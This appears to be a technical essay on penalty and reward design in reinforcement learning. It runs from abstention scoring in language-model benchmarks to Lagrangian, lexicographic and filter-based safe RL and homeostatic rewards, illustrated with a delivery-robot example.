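In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that common benchmarks set the penalty for wrong answers to c = 0 and give no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight such benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and notes that the best strategy on all of them is never to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions, with a corresponding penalty of c = t/(1 − t). A model that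 can judge how likely it is to be right could then do well at every target by answering only when its confidence is above t. They want to add these targets to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would not remove the incentive to guess on the others.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested c = 1 by using GRPO to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer factual questions. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The other gave 0 for abstaining. The table shows averages over four benchmarks when the models could use retrieved documents.

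| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None, prompted only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama | Abstaining scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama | Abstaining scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen | None, prompted only | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen | Abstaining scores −1 | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen | Abstaining scores 0 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

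Changing the score for abstaining moved behaviour in the direction the formula predicts. The effect was larger without documents, where raising the score from −1 to 0 cut Qwen's wrong answers from 70.6% of questions to 12.9% and its right answers from 28.6% to 18.6%.

The models also seem to have abstained on roughly the right questions. For Llama with documents, scoring abstention at 0 lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 percentage points and raised abstention by 36.7 points. If the two versions were otherwise alike, the model would have got about 21% of the extra questions it declined right, well below the 50% threshold. Neither model reached the optimum, though. A model that always abstains scores 0, but on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, all the models trained with this reward scored below that, so they still answered too often.

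GRPO can produce the right threshold for abstaining even though no part of the algorithm measures confidence. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and an abstention scores 0. In a group of n answers with a right ones and b wrong ones, the average score is (a − c·b)/n. An abstention therefore has a positive advantage exactly when c·b is greater than a, or equivalently when the share of right answers among the attempts is below c/(1 + c). When c = 1, a group with one right answer and three wrong ones still encourages abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe any group with at least one right answer as discouraging it.

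These results come from one team and two models of modest size, and the main comparison doesn't test the stricter thresholds of 75% and 90%. Wei and colleagues also use the same score, right answers minus wrong ones, as both the reward and the measure of truthfulness. A higher score shows that training worked, but its value to users depends on whether a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

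### Learning from wrong answers alone

Rewards and penalties also change the network in different ways, even when they favour the same policy. A network typically gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the robot's probabilities are 0.6 for turning left, 0.3 for turning right and 0.1 for stopping. If it turns left and earns +1, the policy-gradient rule changes the three scores in proportion to +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. If it earns −1, the changes are −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. So a reward for turning left makes both alternatives less likely, even if turning right is just as good, whereas a penalty makes both more likely and raises the score of the more probable one most.

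Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested reward and punishment separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. One version learned only from right answers (+1) and another only from wrong answers (−1). They compared these versions with GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that uses a critic. They measured how often at least one of k attempts was right. For large k, this shows whether the model can still find many different solutions.

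| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

The model that never received a reward for a right answer did almost as well on the first attempt as the models trained by standard methods, and it kept its range of solutions. The model that learned only from right answers lost some of that range. The MATH results are the main evidence for this, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the difference between 53.3% and 43.3% is three problems.

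This difference is surprising because the two versions have the same goal in theory. One maximises the probability of a right answer and the other minimises the probability of a wrong one. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the two updates would be identical with unlimited samples and tiny steps. The difference must come from practical details, such as learning from eight answers at a time and making several updates on each batch.

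Sampling can matter if, for example, the robot has two equally good corridors that each always earn +1. Each trip makes the corridor just used more likely and the other less likely. These effects cancel on average, but chance may favour one corridor for a while, and the robot can end up using only that one. If it learned only from penalties, its policy wouldn't change, because neither corridor earns one. Zhu and colleagues likewise note that their updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes. Subtracting a baseline would also prevent the drift here, since every trip would have an advantage of zero. GRPO subtracts a baseline and still lost some range on MATH, so drift on solved problems can't be the whole explanation.

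A model can learn this much from wrong answers only if it already gives good alternatives a reasonable probability. Zhu and colleagues' other test used Qwen3-4B, which can work with or without a long reasoning phase, and they trained it without one. Learning from wrong answers alone raised its first-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as the 94.5% it already achieved with the reasoning phase. The model therefore had the skill before training, and Zhu and colleagues recommend the approach for models with strong prior knowledge. A model that starts with no ability to solve a problem would learn only which of its many bad answers to avoid.

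The kind of mistake matters too. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that training on plausible wrong answers improved performance on multiple-choice tests more than training on other wrong answers. During a critical phase of training, their method gained more per example from wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning did from right ones. Training on right answers alone did little to make plausible wrong ones less likely. Their method compares probabilities rather than using policy gradients, so it supports Zhu and colleagues only indirectly. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the same idea by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

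### When the answers are old

Zhu and colleagues trained on answers sampled from the model itself. Many systems save time by also reusing answers from an earlier version of the model, which is called off-policy training. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies how to balance right and wrong answers in off-policy training. It uses the advantage A = r − V, where r is the reward and V is a baseline that the designer can adjust.

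Suppose 40% of the old answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If the baseline V is 0.4, right answers have an advantage of 0.6 and wrong ones −0.4. Lowering V to 0.3 changes these to 0.7 and −0.3, so training rewards right answers more and punishes wrong ones less. This adds a push towards every old answer, right or wrong. The push would average out to zero if the answers came from the current policy, but it doesn't with old answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both describe it as a form of imitation that keeps the new policy close to the old one.

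Arnal and colleagues prove that their algorithm improves the policy when V is no higher than the expected reward. They conclude that off-policy training should give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones, and they report supporting results from a simple simulated choice problem and from language models trained on reasoning tasks. One reason is that an old policy may have given a wrong answer that the current model would almost never give. The update still lowers that answer's score at nearly full strength, and the freed probability may not go to right answers.

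An outside test of a lowered baseline gave mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks when both were trained on old answers. The average score was 48.4% with the lowered baseline and 46.4% with GRPO. Scores were higher on four benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2%, up from 70.2%), but lower on the other three, all drawn from competitions. *ASymPO* (2026) also finds that balance matters when answers are old, and traces unstable training to right and wrong answers no longer contributing equally to the loss.

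Zhu and colleagues favour learning from wrong answers, while Arnal and colleagues favour learning from right ones. These views are compatible because a fresh wrong answer shows a mistake the model still makes, but the model may have already stopped making the mistake in an old one.

Weighting right and wrong answers unequally can change a model's priorities if it has a third option, such as abstaining. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on both right and wrong answers, giving right answers a tenth of the weight. *AGPO* (2026) describes this as a reward of +0.1 for right and −1 for wrong. On MATH, the model matched PPO's 76.6% on the first attempt and solved 96.7% of problems within 256 attempts. When every answer is either right or wrong, these rewards favour the same policy as +1 and −1. But if the model can also abstain for a score of 0, the confidence it needs before answering is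 worthwhile rises from 50% to 91%, because a wrong answer loses ten times what a right one earns.

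## How large must a penalty be, and what if it is infinite?

The delivery robot's owner presumably wants it to take the careful long route, but that is its best policy only when the vase penalty P is between about 44 and 200. If a designer sets P to 1,000 to be safe, the robot never breaks a vase, but it also never delivers a parcel.

The lower limit depends only on the steps and risks of the two routes. The upper limit, (10 − 8)/0.01 = 200, is the penalty at which the long route is worth no more than staying docked, so it also depends on the delivery reward. Doubling that reward to 20 raises the upper limit to 1,200 and leaves the lower limit at 44, so a designer with an overcautious robot can raise the delivery reward instead of cutting the penalty.

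Sometimes no penalty, however large or small, makes the long route the best choice. If the long route had a 5% risk instead of 1%, it would beat the short route only above P = 80, where both routes are worth less than staying docked. As P rose, the best policy would switch straight from the short route to staying docked.

Even a penalty inside the range can make an untrained robot stay at home, an outcome Knox and colleagues accept for cars. If the robot breaks a vase on one in ten of its long trips, each long trip is worth 2 − 10 = −8 on average at P = 100, so the penalty may need to start lower.

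### A penalty that rules out dangerous actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) works out how large a penalty must be for the best policy to avoid every dangerous action. The designer lists the unsafe states, such as a robot lying on the floor. Some other states lead to an unsafe one whatever the agent does, such as when a car is too fast and too close to stop for a pedestrian. Thomas and colleagues assume that the world has no randomness and that a dangerous action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. Once in an unsafe state, the agent stays there and loses C at every later step.

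At best, a dangerous action earns the largest possible reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C for ever. The discounted total is

[r_max·(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H]/(1 − γ)

At worst, a safe action earns the smallest possible reward, r_min, for ever, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is sure to be better if this second total is larger, which means

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H = 10, about 1.73 if H = 100 and about 151 if H = 500. C must grow with H because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. The agent loses C at every step, which adds up to 100·C when γ = 0.99, so the equivalent single penalties are about 11, 173 and 15,000.

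The agent also loses all its future rewards when it enters an unsafe state, so a small C can be enough. If the rewards run from −1 to 0 instead, the agent has no positive rewards to lose, and the minimum C at H = 10 rises to 1.11. Any C below 1 could make the unsafe state an escape from the step penalties, as the stairs were for the wandering robot.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) offsets discounting by increasing the penalty over time. An agent that enters the unsafe region at step t loses 1/(γ^t·(1 − γ)), which for γ = 0.99 is 100 at the start and 273 at step 100. Discounted back to the start of the episode, both penalties equal 100. Unlike a fixed penalty, this keeps the values of states from which failure is unavoidable clearly separate from those of safe states, but the state must include the time.

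The bound of Thomas and colleagues holds only if safe actions carry no risk, which isn't true for the delivery robot. In an appendix, they sketch a version for random worlds, where a safe action leads to harm with probability below p and a dangerous one leads to harm within H steps with probability at least q. Raising C then lowers the guaranteed value of the safe action too, so it helps only if q·γ^H is greater than p. This condition can hold if dangerous actions are clearly more likely than safe ones to lead to harm, although Thomas and colleagues also state that q cannot exceed p, which would rule it out. With p = 0.01, q = 0.1, H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed about 11.3, more than 100 times the figure for a world without randomness.

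Even then, the bound is only a lower limit. A C above it makes the long route better than the short one, but a large C could also make the dock better than both.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated walking and running robots. Their algorithm learns to predict the robot's movements, simulates 10 steps ahead, and sets C from the largest and smallest rewards so far. It earned returns similar to or better than those of several other safety methods, with a fraction of the falls and other violations. When they set C by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward. The theoretical guarantee does not cover the algorithm they ran. Its proof relies on the most pessimistic of several predictions, but they averaged the predictions because this worked better.

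*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same argument to training on recorded data, using it to decide how low a critic should value unsafe actions.

A penalty can also come before the harm. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and subtract λ times that probability from the reward at every step. They assume that the risk rises steadily on the way to harm and derive a minimum for λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, a 10-step path that starts with no risk, and a danger threshold of 50%, the minimum is about 4.1. They compare a harmful path with a harmless one of equal length, so this minimum doesn't account for the rewards the agent forfeits after the harm.

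### A penalty computed from the environment

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task's other rewards are. By "safe" they mean that no other policy has a lower chance of ending in an unsafe state. Their tasks have no discounting and end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. The reward for an unsafe ending, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

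min{R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/K}

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards for a step. D is the diameter, the longest average time to the end of the task from any state, under any policy that is sure to end it. K, which the paper writes as C, is the controllability, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. The product (R_max − R_min)·D is the most that a dangerous policy could gain over a safe one before the end. Dividing by K serves the same purpose as dividing by 0.09 for the robot's two routes, since a penalty can separate two policies only through the difference in their risks.

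The delivery robot's trips don't end when a vase breaks, so the theorem applies to them only loosely, but comparing its penalty with the one the robot needs is still useful. The smallest reward is −1, the largest is 9, for the step that completes a delivery, and D is 8. If the robot must take one of the two routes, K is 0.09 and the formula gives a penalty of 889, 20 times the 44.4 that the robot needs. If it may stay docked, K is 0.01 and the penalty is 8,000. The robot would then stay docked, as the definition of safety requires.

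The 2023 paper also claims that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe whatever the task rewards are. A simple task disproves this. Suppose an agent stands between two exits, each one step away, and rewards range from 0 to 1. D and K are both 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −1. If the reward is 1 at the safe exit and 0 at the unsafe one, the agent takes the safe exit even with no penalty.

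The bound is therefore for the worst case. It is exact in one of the paper's examples, where the agent loses 1 per step and can reach the unsafe state in one step or the goal in two. Only a penalty above 2 makes the longer path better. In other cases, the bound can be higher than even the worst case requires. For the robot's two routes, the least favourable rewards between −1 and 9 would be 9 for each of the 4 steps on the short route and −1 for each of the 8 steps on the long one. The difference is 44, so a penalty of 489 would be enough.

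Taken literally, the definition of K gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which makes the penalty infinite. The definition makes sense only for pairs of policies that differ in safety.

Later versions make weaker claims. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in a poster also titled *ROSARL*, bound the Minmax penalty from above and below instead of giving its exact value. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every environment. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, present a practical rule that the 2023 version used in much the same form. The agent tracks its lowest and highest value estimates and uses the difference between them as the penalty, so the designer has nothing to tune.

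In the 2023 tests, an agent crossed a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. It earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and random moves replaced a quarter of its own. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried lava penalties from 0 to 5. With small penalties, agents ended up in the lava, and with large ones they took longer to learn. The penalty that the agent estimated for itself balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the researchers made the agent's moves more random.

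They then tested the learned penalty in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, after making one task harder by ending the episode at any collision. The penalty led to a much lower failure rate than an ordinary algorithm and two constrained ones. Returns were lower, partly because the agent was also rewarded for moving towards the goal, and it took detours to avoid collisions.

Using the same penalty for every harm makes an agent extremely cautious. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less bad than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty to the harm. Any reduction in the penalty removes the guarantee for the lesser harms, though most owners would probably want that trade-off for vases.

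### Letting training adjust the penalty

An owner may find it easier to name an acceptable amount of damage than to choose P. A constrained decision process uses that amount, such as 0.05 broken vases per trip, as a limit d on the expected cost J_c while the agent maximises its expected reward J_r. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable size λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Zhang and Guo write the problem as

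min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)]

For any fixed λ, the best policy is the one that maximises reward minus λ times cost, so λ does the same job as P. The difference is that training changes it. After each round the algorithm raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 100. It takes the short route and breaks 0.1 vases per trip, which is 0.05 too many, so λ rises by 5. After nine rounds λ is 45, just above the threshold of 44.4, and the robot switches to the long route. Breakages fall to 0.01, which is 0.04 below the limit, so λ drops by 4 to 41 and the robot returns to the short route. From then on λ hovers around 44. The robot takes the short route in four rounds out of nine, so its breakages average exactly 0.05.

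The average over training meets the limit, but the final policy may not, because it breaks either 0.1 or 0.01 vases per trip depending on the round in which training stops. The best policy within the limit mixes the two routes and earns about 3.8 per trip before penalties, compared with 2 for the long route alone. No fixed λ makes that mixture score higher than every other policy, because at λ = 44.4 the two routes and all mixtures of them score the same. A network that shifts its probabilities gradually may swing less between the routes, but they would still be tied at 44.4.

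With a limit of zero, the cost can never fall below the limit, so λ can only rise or stay the same. The robot's λ would rise until it passed 200, then stop, with the robot in its dock. If even the dock carried some risk, λ would grow forever.

In practice, agents can exceed such limits. In the harder Safety Gym task of 2023, both constrained algorithms had a limit of zero and still collided relatively often. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) write in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods may perform well in some cases but offer no formal guarantee, and that catastrophic failures can still occur after training.

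The evidence is more favourable for learning from fixed data. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as a contest between a policy and an adjustable penalty. They prove that their method is approximately optimal if its learning components work well, and report that it reliably enforced cost limits on a standard benchmark.

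Automatic adjustment doesn't remove the need for tuning either. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, complain that Lagrangian methods require intricate reward engineering. The settings in Thomas and colleagues' comparisons support this. For one Lagrangian method, they chose a parameter from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and settled on 1,000 for two of the robots and 1 for the other two.

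A limit on an average also permits rare disasters, even when the limit is always met. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues make this objection in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, for systems where a single failure is unacceptable. They describe a requirement of no failures as the limiting case of a constrained process, where the constraint's threshold is zero or the penalty is infinite.

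### What an infinite penalty does

If P is infinite, which seems a natural way to say that vases must never break, both routes are worth minus infinity. The short route is worth 6 − 0.1·∞, and the long route still has a 1% chance of an infinite loss. Only the dock has a finite value.

Now suppose the dock is on a shelf that might collapse onto a vase. Every option is then worth minus infinity. A careful trip has the same value as a reckless one or driving straight into a vase, so the infinite penalty gives the robot no reason to be careful.

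The ranking disappears only when P is infinite. If the robot must make a trip, the long route is better at every finite P above 44.4. Large finite penalties can still have odd results. The robot that can choose its speed takes √(0.1P) steps if it has to go out, so at P = 100,000 it takes 100 steps to deliver one parcel.

Some definitions of safety have the same effect as an infinite penalty without using a number. *SafeAdapt* (2026) labels an action unsafe if there is any chance that the next state will be unsafe, and describes this definition as conservative. If every action carries some risk of leading to an unsafe state, the definition labels them all unsafe.

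A network cannot learn from an infinite penalty, although a computer can store minus infinity as a value. In the Q-learning rule, one such penalty makes both the target and the updated estimate minus infinity. The next update to that estimate adds plus infinity to minus infinity, which is undefined, so the computer records the result as "not a number". A network fails sooner, because the first infinite penalty makes both the squared error and the change to the parameters infinite. Since all states share those parameters, one broken vase can ruin the robot's estimates for the whole building.

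GRPO fails in a similar way. If one answer in a group scores minus infinity, the group's average is also minus infinity. Subtracting that average gives the other answers an advantage of plus infinity, while the bad answer's advantage is minus infinity plus infinity, which is undefined.

Programmers who want an infinite penalty therefore tend to use a huge number such as a billion, but this also causes problems. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a billion are 64 apart, so adding a step penalty of 1 to a billion changes nothing. Rare accidents also produce enormous errors, which swamp everything else the network is learning. Methods that divide scores by their spread within a group avoid these large errors, but they remove much of the penalty's intended size.

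### Putting one goal strictly first

The owner with the infinite penalty probably wants a lexicographic ordering with breakages first. No finite penalty can express the full ordering, because the ordering violates the continuity axiom, but an algorithm can follow it by keeping the goals separate.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of algorithm. The value-based kind learns one estimate per goal. To choose an action, it first keeps only the actions whose estimate on the top goal is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among these, it keeps the ones within τ of the best on the second goal, and so on down the list.

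For the robot, the top goal is to avoid breakages, with values of −0.1 for the short route, −0.01 for the long one and 0 for the dock. The second goal is the usual reward without the vase penalty, with values of 6, 2 and 0. The choice depends on τ:

| Tolerance τ | Options that remain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Dock | Dock |
| 0.05 | Long route, dock | Long route |
| 0.2 | Short route, long route, dock | Short route |

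With a very small tolerance, the second goal almost never matters, because two options rarely tie exactly on the first. The robot would choose a route with a 1.00% risk over one with a 1.01% risk, even if the safer route took an hour longer. In a trained network, such small differences may just be estimation errors, so the robot's route could depend on errors in estimating the first goal and not at all on parcels.

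A tolerance, τ, lets the agent accept slightly more breakage to serve the lower goal. Unlike P, it is measured in breakages, so the range that selects the long route, from 0.01 to 0.1, stays the same if the designer changes the delivery reward to 20 or 1,000. But these small losses add up over many choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent can lose up to τ/(1 − γ) on the top goal. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.05, the limit is 5 broken vases, with later ones discounted.

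The proof that the algorithm reaches the exact lexicographic optimum requires τ to be smaller than the smallest gap between any two action values, and a designer generally cannot know that gap in advance. The proof also assumes a finite world in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The other kind of algorithm uses policy gradients and trains a single policy network. It first improves the top goal, then improves the second without letting the first fall by more than τ. Lagrange multipliers enforce this constraint, so one network can learn a strict priority from a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

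A constrained method requires the designer to know what limit is achievable, while a lexicographic method doesn't. If the safest possible policy in a building breaks 0.2 vases per trip, no policy can meet a limit of 0.05, but a lexicographic method can still favor the policy that breaks the fewest. In a building where the robot could break fewer than 0.05 vases per trip, a constrained robot will still break up to that limit whenever doing so saves time, whereas a lexicographic robot will break as few as it can.

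Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. In the first task, an agent balanced a pole on a cart that had to stay within a safe region. The value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward among the agents that stayed fairly safe. The two policy-gradient versions avoided the unsafe region more aggressively and earned less.

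The second task was a large grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten was random. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. An agent that puts safety first on this grid has little reason to go anywhere, like the strict owner's delivery robot. The policy-gradient agents were less strict about safety. They were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more than either.

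The third task was to drive through a busy intersection. None of the algorithms learned to collide less than a car acting at random, but they did learn to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues count this as failing gracefully, because performance on the second goal improved even though the first was too hard. An owner whose first priority was avoiding collisions might have preferred the car to stay where it was.

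A threshold gives the lower goal room more directly. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) belongs to a line of work in which a higher goal stops counting once it is met well enough. With a threshold of 0.05 breakages, the long route and the dock both pass, so the robot takes the long route for the sake of the parcel. If no option passes, it takes the safest. The tolerance τ is relative to the best option available, so in a dangerous building it would accept more breakages than the threshold does.

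Near the threshold, an error of 0.002 in the estimate of expected breakages can change the robot's behaviour completely, because a route with 0.049 expected breakages passes and one with 0.051 fails.

### Removing dangerous actions

A designer can also block dangerous actions. Setting an action's score in the policy network to minus infinity makes its probability exactly zero. Infinity causes no trouble here because it is never added to the rewards. The designer needs a list of forbidden actions for each state and must leave at least one action available.

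When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, a program called a safety filter can replace each dangerous action with a safe one. Oh and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could put the agent in a state from which it cannot stay safe forever. They prove that an agent trained and used with such a filter can match the long-run return of the best policy that never fails. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, agents with a filter had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as agents without one. Sharpless and colleagues note that hard constraints often worsen performance. This is compatible with the findings of Oh and colleagues, whose proof does not cover filters that block more actions than necessary.

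Penalties can still be necessary when a filter is used. If the filter turns many different dangerous actions into the same safe one, they all earn the same reward, which gives the agent no indication of how to improve. Designers often add a penalty that grows with the square of the filter's correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) points out that this penalty changes what the agent is optimising.

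*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested correction penalties with weights from 0.1 to 100. Training with the filter and these penalties raised the return by up to 7.3% over standard training without a penalty for violations, but by only 2.0% over the best standard version. The fastest filtered agent reached 80% of its final performance seven times faster than the fastest standard one. With the filter, violations still occurred in 0.22% of training steps.

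Strong safety guarantees require a good model of the system being controlled. Yun and colleagues train a backup policy that steers a vehicle to a small region already proven safe, and allow only actions from which the backup policy can still reach that region. In simulations of a lane-keeping vehicle and a quadrotor drone, they report 100% safety and better performance than every method they compared it with. Their proof assumes that the vehicle responds to each command without randomness and that the designer knows exactly what the response will be.

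A perfect filter would forbid the delivery robot from taking either route, since it might break a vase on both. The robot could leave its dock only if the owner decided to treat a 1% risk as zero.

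## What do convex penalties and diminishing rewards do?

So far, the penalty has been the same P for each broken vase, however many the robot has already broken. A convex penalty grows faster than the breach, and the usual choice is the square of the breach. A linear penalty of 1 per minute deducts 2 in total whether two deliveries are each 1 minute late or one delivery is 2 minutes late. A squared penalty deducts 1 + 1 = 2 for the two short delays and 2² = 4 for the long one, so the robot loses less reward by spreading the same total delay over more deliveries.

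A squared penalty also gives the largest reward for improving the goal that is furthest from being met. If Anna's parcel is 3 minutes late and Ben's is 1 minute late, saving a minute for Anna cuts the penalty by 9 − 4 = 5, while saving one for Ben cuts it by only 1. Variance also raises the average penalty, because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. A route that is always 2 minutes late has a penalty of 4 per trip, while one that is on time half the time and 4 minutes late otherwise has the same average delay but an average penalty of 8.

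Diminishing rewards similarly favor policies that spread their gains across goals. Of the three policies that scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals, the balanced one was not the best under any fixed weights. But if the designer rewards each score x with ln(1 + x), the balanced policy earns 2·ln 5 ≈ 3.22, while the other two earn ln 11 ≈ 2.40 each.

Squaring doesn't change the penalty for an event that either happens or doesn't. A trip that breaks at most one vase gets the same penalty with or without the square, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Squaring also gives small breaches very small penalties. A hundred delays of 0.1 minutes add up to 10 minutes, but their squares add up to only 1, the same as for a single one-minute delay. A designer who cares about total delay should therefore also keep a linear term.

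### Why a squared penalty leaves the cap slightly broken

Suppose the robot earns 1 point per unit of speed x, and the owner wants to cap its speed at 1. With a squared penalty above the cap, the robot maximises

x − (k/2)(x − 1)²

The slope of this expression is 1 − k(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + 1/k. The best speed is 1.1 for k = 10 and 1.01 for k = 100, and it stays above 1 for every finite k. This is because the penalty is almost flat just above the cap, so a little extra speed adds its full reward and almost no penalty.

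A linear penalty of c per unit above the cap holds the robot at exactly 1 if c is greater than 1. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty. It fails badly when the designer underestimates the gain from a breach. If speed is actually worth 3 points per unit and c is 2, the robot gains a net point for every extra unit and drives as fast as it can. The squared penalty with k = 10 would limit it to 1.3.

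Using both penalties is safer than using either alone. With c = 2 and k = 10, the robot stays at 1 as long as speed is worth less than 2 and reaches only 1.1 if speed is worth 3.

### Steps, episodes and running totals

Suppose the robot makes 10 units of noise on a trip. If the designer squares the noise at each step and adds the results, the robot loses 10 points for ten steps of 1 unit and 100 points for a single step of 10 units. If the designer squares the trip's total instead, the robot loses 100 points either way. Squaring each step suits noise that wakes people only when it is loud, and squaring the total suits harm that builds up.

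Mertens, Alegre and colleagues point out in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) that both kinds of harm can occur in one task. In their example, a program assigns three workers to three toxic jobs each day for a month. The workers differ in skill, and the least skilled absorb the most. The intended limits are a dose of about 25 per day and 400 per month. If each worker keeps the job that matches their skill, the most skilled one receives 17.5 on an average day, within the daily limit, but 525 over the month, which exceeds the monthly limit.

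Mertens and colleagues trained agents with an S-shaped curve applied to each day's dose, to each month's total or to the average monthly total. With the daily curve, the agents kept workers in their usual jobs. With the monthly curve, they rotated workers, which held everyone near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. With the curve for the average, they protected two workers and overexposed the least skilled one, and they did both to a greater degree when all three curves were combined.

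The shape of the curve helps explain the overexposure. An S-shaped curve flattens beyond the limit, so further harm to someone already far above it barely changes the score. Three monthly doses of 400 score 1.5 under the published formula, while two of 300 and one of 1,000 score about 1.8. A squared penalty would favour the equal doses by a wide margin. The formula is the same for single months and for averages, so the fair rotation may come more from the training algorithm than from the objective. Each objective had its own algorithm and only three training runs, and Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration.

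A curve on the total also changes what the agent needs to observe. Suppose the owner deducts 10n² for n broken vases in a week. The first breakage loses 10 points, the second 30 and the third 50. The short route is worth its risk only if a breakage loses less than about 44 points, so the robot should stop using it after two breakages, and it has to observe n to do that.

Vamplew and Foale (2026) give a small example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. One of two goals, picked at random, first receives 4 points, and the agent then chooses which goal receives another 4. The utility is the lower of the two totals. An agent that sees the running totals always scores 4. Without them, it picks the wrong goal half the time and averages 2.

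Such an agent still needs its rewards after training ends, to keep the totals up to date. Rewards are easy to provide in a video game, but a robot's may come from motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras that exist only in the laboratory. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, and letting the agent learn with those predictions from the start. In their example, the model would predict the average, 2 points for each goal, which doesn't help the agent choose. An agent that has only these predictions should take a second option that guarantees 3 points for each goal, even though an agent with exact totals should ignore it.

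Applying a curve to reward totals can also break the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests treating the shaping reward as a separate objective, so that the curve applies only to the real rewards.

### Rewards that shrink as a need is met

Animals value food less when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward. Each internal variable hᵢ, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point hᵢ*. The drive D measures how far the animal is from its set points, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

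D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(before) − D(after)

The exponents satisfy n > m > 1. With n = 4, m = 2 and food as the only need, D is the square of the shortfall. An agent that is 6 units short of food and eats 2 units gets a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. An agent that is 2 units short gets 4 − 0 = 4 for the same meal, and an agent already at its set point gets 0 − 4 = −4 because it overeats.

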